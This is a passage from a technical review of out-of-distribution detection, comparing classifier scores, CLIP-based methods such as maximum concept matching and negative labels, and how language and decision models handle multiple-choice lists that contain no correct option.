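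Combining scores gave mixed results. Adding MSP and the Mahalanobis score, after putting both on a common scale, improved detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which combines a feature residual with log-sum-exp, did not consistently beat MSP or the Mahalanobis score.

### Outside examples help with similar inputs

Retraining with a "none" class supplies some of the missing information. Li and colleagues tested this with a network that had two ordinary classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class for outside images, trained on images of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outside images, but not hamsters and mice. Bottles resemble cups, and hamsters look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

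Larger tests gave similar results. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) divided ImageNet classes into seen classes, outside classes available for training, and outside classes kept for the final test. Most methods worked well on the outside classes from training but tended to do poorly on the new ones, especially when these resembled the seen classes. Training with the Entropic Open-Set loss, which teaches the network to give every class equal probability on outside examples, improved almost all the post-hoc methods they tested.

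Such training can also make a classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, taking the outside examples from TIN-597, a collection whose classes do not overlap with those of the test sets. The network detected most kinds of outside image better than before, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on photographs that showed CIFAR-10 classes but came from other sources or had noise, blur or similar damage. These photographs are valid inputs, so the network should still classify them correctly.

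### Can a score be useful if it measures something else?

Li and colleagues conclude that scores based on logits measure how uncertain the network is about which training class to choose, while distances between features measure how unusual the features are. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from outside the training classes.

They make the same objection to density. In their example, valid inputs are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outside inputs are drawn from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The density of valid inputs falls with distance from 0 in both directions, and using the exact density as a score gives an AUROC of 0.86.

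A cruder rule, which scores lower numbers as more valid, has an AUROC of 0.92. It does better than the exact density model because a number like −2 is rare among valid inputs but about 400 times rarer among outside ones. A density model with its mean moved far below zero would rank inputs in nearly the same order as this rule, so it would detect outside inputs better than the exact model even though it fits the valid data very badly.

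A score can still be useful if the quantity it measures usually differs between valid and outside inputs. On ResNet-50, SCALE rejected 89% of the iNaturalist images while keeping 95% of the valid ones. The examples from Li and colleagues prove that this kind of success is not guaranteed, but a filter like this may still prevent many errors for someone who knows roughly which outside inputs to expect and can test the score on them.

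This defence justifies using a score to accept or reject inputs, but not treating the score as the probability that an input is valid. It also assumes that the errors that matter come from outside inputs.

### Counting wrong answers on valid inputs

Users usually want to avoid wrong answers, many of which come from valid inputs. According to *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), Xia and Bouganis found that many methods that beat MSP at detecting outside inputs were worse than MSP at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on valid inputs.

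This can reverse the ranking of two scores. Suppose a classifier receives 100 outside inputs and 900 valid ones, and gets 720 of the valid inputs right and 180 wrong. Two scores each reject 45 (5%) of the valid inputs. Score A rejects more of the outside inputs than score B does, but the valid inputs it rejects are a random sample. Most of the valid inputs that score B rejects are ones the classifier got wrong.

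| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inputs accepted (FPR95) | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct answers accepted | 684 | 715 |
| Wrong answers on valid inputs accepted | 171 | 140 |
| Share of accepted inputs with a wrong answer | 23.6% | 21.9% |

Score A has the better FPR95, but score B gives users fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. If outside inputs were more common, A would be the better choice.

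In the AlexNet experiment, exponential Latent Cognizance accepted misclassified valid photographs about as rarely as outside ones, which suggests that the two kinds of error do overlap. This helps users who want to block both.

Xia and Bouganis tried to avoid the trade-off by adding a second score to a softmax-based one. According to Ray and Srivastava, the combination matched or beat MSP at separating outside inputs from correctly classified ones across a range of datasets and networks.

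Bisgin and colleagues use the Open-Set Classification Rate curve, which takes both errors into account. It plots the share of valid inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of outside inputs it accepts. They note that many papers reduce the curve to a single number without explaining how, which makes the papers' results hard to compare.

### How test images and tuning affect the results

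Some "outside" test sets contain valid images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. If 10% of an outside set is valid, even a perfect measure of validity would have an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR95 of 9.5%, because correctly scoring those images as valid would count as an error.

The reverse error also occurs. Volkov and colleagues found no object from any of the thousand classes in 3.8% of ImageNet's validation images. If the benchmark counts these images as valid, even a perfect detector can reach an AUROC of only about 0.98. These limits are small compared with the errors on the near sets, but large enough to make it hard to compare methods that differ by a point or two.

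Detection can look easier than it is when a network has already trained on images of the outside classes. Li and colleagues compared the ImageNet accuracy of 54 networks with how well MSP detected ImageNet-OOD. Among the weaker networks, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. But some of the strongest networks, which had first trained on ImageNet-21K, had a much higher AUROC with almost no difference in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned from images of its classes. SSB-Hard also comes from ImageNet-21K. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using only networks trained on the thousand-class ImageNet.

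The first version of OpenOOD had a similar flaw for methods that train with outside examples. Some classes in those examples also appeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 removes this overlap.

Tuning gives some methods an advantage. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate outside images for choosing a method's settings, which is better than using the test images, as earlier papers did. For ImageNet, however, these images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far test sets. Kim and colleagues used them to choose the settings for SCALE, ReAct and their own method. A user without suitable outside images might choose worse settings. MSP, the maximum logit and log-sum-exp at temperature one have no settings to tune.

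### How the threshold affects the results

Which score performs better can depend on the measure. On the near sets with ConvNeXt-B, the revised version of SCALE has a slightly higher AUROC than MSP (0.79 against 0.78), but it wrongly accepts more outside images at the 95% setting (75% against 71%).

The two conventions for FPR95 can also give the same detector very different results. For MSP on ResNet-50 with NINCO as the outside set, Kim and colleagues and Gursoy and Mansard both report an AUROC of 0.80. Their FPR95 values are 75.9% and 56.8% respectively, because Kim and colleagues set the threshold using the valid images, and Gursoy and Mansard set it using the outside ones.

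A user who has no outside examples can set a threshold only from valid images. A threshold set to accept 95% of those images will accept 95% of later valid inputs only if they resemble the images used to set it. If a dirty camera lens makes photographs of the training classes look unusual, the detector might reject far more than 5% of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding images such as blurred or restyled photographs to the valid set, and found that detection became considerably harder for all current methods.

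### What FPR95 means at different base rates

A detector's usefulness depends on how common outside inputs are, which does not affect FPR95. Suppose ResNet-50 receives 10,000 images, and the threshold accepts 95% of the valid ones. The table compares MSP on images like those in the near sets (FPR95 of 80%) with SCALE on images like those in the far sets (FPR95 of 18%).

| Outside images in traffic | FPR95 | Valid images rejected | Outside images rejected | Outside share of accepted images | Outside share of rejected images |
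|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100) | 80% | 495 | 20 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 1% (100) | 18% | 495 | 82 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 50% (5,000) | 80% | 250 | 1,000 | 46% | 80% |
| 50% (5,000) | 18% | 250 | 4,100 | 16% | 94% |

When outside images are rare, most of the rejected images are valid. In the first row, the detector rejects about 25 valid images for every outside image it catches, and it lowers the share of outside images among those accepted only from 1% to 0.8%. SCALE does much better in the second row, but it still rejects six valid images for each outside one. Rejecting this many valid images may be worthwhile if a person can easily review them, or if accepting an outside image would cause serious harm.

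When half the images are from outside the training classes, a rejection is usually right, but acceptance becomes the problem. Outside images make up 46% of those MSP accepts, and 16% even with SCALE. As Bayes' rule implies, the same score corresponds to very different probabilities that an image is valid at the two base rates.

### Inputs chosen to deceive the scores

All these figures are for inputs that nobody selected or altered to get past the detector. Nguyen and colleagues and Hein and colleagues had already searched for and found meaningless images that produce a softmax output near one, so a threshold on MSP offers little protection against someone looking for such images.

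Gursoy and Mansard tested a different kind of manipulation, using ten standard methods to make small changes to valid ImageNet photographs so that a network would misclassify them. They then measured how well each score separated the altered photographs from the originals. Across the four networks, the average AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.61 for MSP, from 0.55 to 0.70 for the energy score, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for their own method, TriScore. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.71 for PRO, which looks for the small change to each input that most lowers its validity score.

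The altered photographs are still valid inputs, so the low AUROCs mean only that the scores detect tampering poorly, a separate task that users often care about.

These changes targeted only the classifier's answer. When Gursoy and Mansard altered images to evade TriScore as well, it failed to detect them reliably. MSP, the maximum logit, GEN and the energy score also missed many of the same images, although the alterations did not target any of those scores.

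## What happens when the classes are listed in a prompt?

The classifiers discussed so far learned a fixed list of classes during training. With a vision-language model, the user writes the list as text when running the model, and a language model's prompt can include a list of possible answers. Probabilities normalised over such a list still add up to one even when nothing on the list is correct.

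### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on 400 million images paired with captions. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector v, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector t of the same length. Training made the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. To classify a picture, the user puts each class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog". CLIP computes the cosine s_k of the angle between v and each phrase's vector t_k, then applies softmax with s_k/τ as the logits, where τ is a temperature. Each t_k replaces the weight vector that an ordinary classifier learns for that class.

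*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) points out that classifying with a list of class names is still closed-world classification, since CLIP will match a tree to "bird" if no other class on the list fits better. The paper defines an outside input by the class names the user supplies, not by the data CLIP was trained on. CLIP may have seen thousands of cacti, but a photograph of one is an outside input if the list is cat, dog and horse. Adding "cactus" to the list makes the same photograph a valid input without changing the model. An input outside the list is therefore no longer necessarily unfamiliar to the model, and the cactus may produce strong features.

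There is also less reason to interpret the outputs as conditional probabilities. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so no training loss pushed its outputs for this list towards the class frequencies.

### Maximum concept matching and the temperature

Ming and colleagues use the largest of these outputs as a post-hoc score, called maximum concept matching (MCM). The formula is the same as for MSP, but they set the temperature to one, which is very high for numbers as close together as CLIP's similarities. The table shows the effect on three images, using invented similarities and the classes husky, malamute and horse.

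| Image | Similarities | Largest output, τ = 0.01 | Largest output, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (valid) | 0.30, 0.29, 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.351 |
| Cactus (outside) | 0.22, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.997 | 0.348 |
| Fox (outside) | 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.339 |

At the low temperature, the husky's resemblance to a malamute lowers its score below those of both outside images. The largest similarity alone cannot separate the husky from the fox. At temperature one, as at any high temperature, the score ranks images almost exactly by how far the largest similarity exceeds the average, which puts the husky narrowly first.

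MCM relies on an outside image being about equally similar to all the listed names. With ImageNet's thousand classes listed and plants, scenes and textures as outside images, it achieved an average AUROC of 0.908 and an FPR95 of 42.7%. Using the largest similarity without softmax gave 0.836 and 69.1%.

Ming and colleagues also prove that, under a version of this assumption, thresholding the softmax score accepts no more outside images than thresholding the largest similarity if τ exceeds a certain bound. They estimate the bound at 0.65 for a list of 100 ImageNet classes, using a threshold of about 0.011. This estimate is fragile, because lowering the threshold to 0.0105 would raise the bound to 1.25, above the temperature they used. The threshold is also barely above 0.01, the lowest score possible with 100 classes, so an MCM score is clearly not the probability that an image is valid.

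The same CLIP model had an average FPR95 of 0.1% with a list of car models, 7.1% with 200 bird species and 32.6% with the 100 ImageNet classes. A narrow list makes plants and scenes easy to reject.

### How negative labels absorb probability

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of words to the list that name none of the user's classes. Their score is the share of the softmax total that goes to the real classes:

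S(x) = (sum of exp(s_k/τ) over the classes) / (the same sum over the classes and the negative labels)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, the negative labels are shrub, teapot and harbour, and τ is 0.01. The similarities in the table are invented and have already been divided by τ.

| | Cat photograph | Cactus photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, horse | 28, 22, 20 | 18, 19, 17 |
| Shrub, teapot, harbour | 17, 18, 16 | 23, 16, 15 |
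| Largest class output without negative labels | 0.997 | 0.665 |
| Largest class output with negative labels | 0.997 | 0.018 |
| Score S(x) | 0.9999 | 0.027 |

"Shrub" is not the right word for a cactus, but it fits better than any of the classes and gets nearly all the probability. For the cat photograph, the classes lose almost no probability.

An ordinary classifier would need example images to learn a weight vector for each new label. CLIP's text encoder produces one from the word itself, so negative labels require no retraining. They also give the level of the similarities a reference point, as the extra logit of a trained "none" class does:

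log odds of S(x) = log-sum-exp over the classes − log-sum-exp over the negative labels

Raising every similarity by the same amount no longer changes the score. But the score is still not a calibrated measure of validity, because listing every negative label twice would halve the odds without adding any information about the image.

Jiang and colleagues take their candidates from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database. They compare each candidate's text vector with those of the class names and keep the 10,000 words furthest from the classes as negative labels. They split these into 100 groups, compute a score with each group and average the results. If one negative label matches an image from one of the classes as well as the correct class name does, the score from a single softmax could drop to 0.5, but the average over 100 groups would drop only to about 0.995.

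The method assumes that outside images match the negative labels more often than valid images do. In a simplified analysis, Jiang and colleagues treat each match as an independent random event. If a valid image matches 1% of the labels and an outside image matches 2%, then 100 labels give about one match and two matches, which are hard to tell apart. With 10,000 labels, the counts are about 100 and 200, and the gap is much larger than the standard deviations of about 10 and 14. However, real labels overlap in meaning, and those added later are closer to the classes. The average results on ImageNet reflect both effects.

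| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp of CLIP's similarities | 0.796 | 82.2% |
| MCM | 0.908 | 43.9% |
| 1,000 negative labels | 0.916 | 36.1% |
| 10,000 negative labels | 0.942 | 25.4% |
| 10,000 negative labels chosen at random | 0.920 | 34.7% |
| 50,000 negative labels | 0.927 | 31.7% |

The log-sum-exp score, which uses the level of the similarities without a reference point, did much worse than MCM. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for networks trained with cross-entropy.

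The 10,000 labels also worked much better on nature photographs, where FPR95 was 1.9%, than on textures, where it was 43.6%, perhaps because common nouns describe a plant better than a surface. Outside classes similar to a listed one are harder to detect, since the selection removes the words nearest to the class names and may discard the one that fits. Even so, with 100 ImageNet classes as valid and ten others as outside, negative labels lowered FPR95 from 60.0% to 40.2%. *NegAS* (2026) applies the idea to object detection and gets the negative labels from a language model instead of a dictionary.

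### LogitGap on CLIP

Liang and colleagues tested LogitGap, the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next largest ones, on the same version of CLIP. Their outside sets (NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD) contain objects from unlisted classes, and MCM did much worse on them than on images of plants, scenes and textures. The fixed version of LogitGap uses the top 20% of the classes. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC averaged over the three sets.

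| Score | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 81.6% / 0.748 | 52.5% / 0.891 |
| MCM | 78.8% / 0.772 | 49.9% / 0.904 |
| Maximum logit | 77.5% / 0.770 | 46.7% / 0.901 |
| LogitGap, fixed | 75.2% / 0.792 | 44.2% / 0.914 |
| LogitGap, N chosen with valid images | 74.9% / 0.794 | 44.2% / 0.914 |

LogitGap was consistently the best of these scores, but with the full list it still accepted three quarters of the outside images. At temperature one, MCM ranks images in almost the same order as LogitGap computed over all the classes, so any advantage LogitGap has over that version of MCM must come mainly from ignoring the class names least similar to the image. Liang and colleagues did not include negative labels in this comparison.

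### Two ways to get probabilities from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. If a prompt offers the answers A to D, those four letters share the total probability with many thousands of other tokens. For example, the letters might get 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, while the other 0.95 goes to tokens such as the first word of "None of these is correct".

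A program that needs probabilities for the four answers can discard all other tokens and rescale. Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, write this step for a list S and original probabilities q as

p_S(o) = q(o) / (sum of q over the options in S)

The four answers now have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which no longer show that their original total was 0.05. That total was the probability that the reply begins with one of the four letters, not the probability that the list contains a correct answer. The instruction "reply with a single letter" might raise the total to nearly one without making any answer correct.

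Jev is a decision model, a recent kind of model that returns probabilities for listed choices instead of writing text. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) suspects that rescaling distorts its outputs. In one example, the inferred shares are 0.400 for "true", 0.233 for "false" and 0.367 for "uncertain". Dropping "uncertain" and rescaling raises "true" to 0.400 / 0.633 = 0.632. Porcedda inferred the uncertain share by fitting a curve to Jev's answers on a ten-level scale. The curve fits fairly well, but this doesn't establish that Jev computes such a share internally.

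### Decision models when no choice is correct

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models on lists with no correct choice. In one test, the choices were passages that did not support the answer to a question. In another, they were articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, none of which had been violated in the case described. Munot recorded the mean of the largest probability, then added "none of the above" to the lists and counted how often the models chose it.

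| Model | Passages, largest probability | Passages, chose "none" | Articles, largest probability | Articles, chose "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.61 | 84% | 0.83 | 37% |
| Liquid d1 | 0.67 | 88% | 0.87 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.65 | 79% | 0.87 | 17% |

When exactly one article was correct, all three models had a calibration error of only 1 to 3 percentage points. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) likewise reports that Jev's choice probabilities are well calibrated on ordinary tasks. These probabilities were reliable only when the list contained the answer, and they did little to show when it was missing.

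The models chose "none" in 93% to 100% of cases when the other choices came from unrelated examples, so the extra choice works well for obvious mismatches. GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse to answer, and it refused 46% of the lists of unrelated choices, compared with about 4% of most other lists. It gives no reason for refusing, but a refusal at least avoids dividing a total probability of one among the choices.

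### Can language models reject the whole list?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that a language model may pick the least wrong option rather than identify a right one. Removing the right answer from the options is one way to test this.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with the correct answer replaced by "None of the above". Accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went from 90.1% to 60.3%, a drop of about a third. Replacing a wrong answer had little effect. The token probability of the chosen answer was a poor warning of the errors, since for GPT-4o-mini it fell by only 0.03 on average.

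The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then look for it in the list. Training on such questions raised the accuracy of one small model, Llama 3 8B, from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct. But its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "None of the above" was a wrong option, so part of the gain may come from choosing that phrase more often, whether or not it is correct.

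The list in this test still contains a correct entry. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and let the models reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt instructed them to abstain if no option was valid, and listed the scores as 4 for a correct option, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test, to exclude those it failed because it didn't know the answer.

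| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Chose a wrong option after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

The figures for the other four models were between 8.6% and 27.6%. Kim and Jung removed questions where a remaining option might be defensible, though they may have missed some. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, the figure for GPT-5-mini was 42.2%.

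The wording of the prompt affected the results far more than the size of the penalty. Without the explicit instruction about invalid lists, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time, compared with 9.1% with it. Under this scoring, choosing an option raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of being correct, so guessing is reasonable for a model that treats every list as containing the answer. Changing the penalty to 0.5 or 2 hardly changed the results, even though it moved this threshold to 11% or 33%.

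### Where the comparison with a classifier stops

Unlike a classifier with fixed classes, a language model can write an answer that is not on the list. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) gives credit in its scoring both for pointing out that no option is correct and for supplying the right answer. When a language model picks a wrong option anyway, the cause is its training and instructions, or a program that reads only the option letters. All of these can change without a new output layer.

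CLIP encodes each label separately, so it would compare "none of the above" with the picture as one more phrase, without reference to the other labels. A language model processes the options together, so it can evaluate the list as a whole, but changing the list also changes the model's input.

Li and Chen measured this by predicting a model's accuracy on a new list from its probabilities on an earlier one. The predictions were off by about 0.5 percentage points for decision models, which score each choice separately, and by 1.6 to 15.8 points for two ordinary language models. Rescaling a language model's old probabilities therefore does not reliably predict what it would answer if the list were shorter or included a "none of the above" option.
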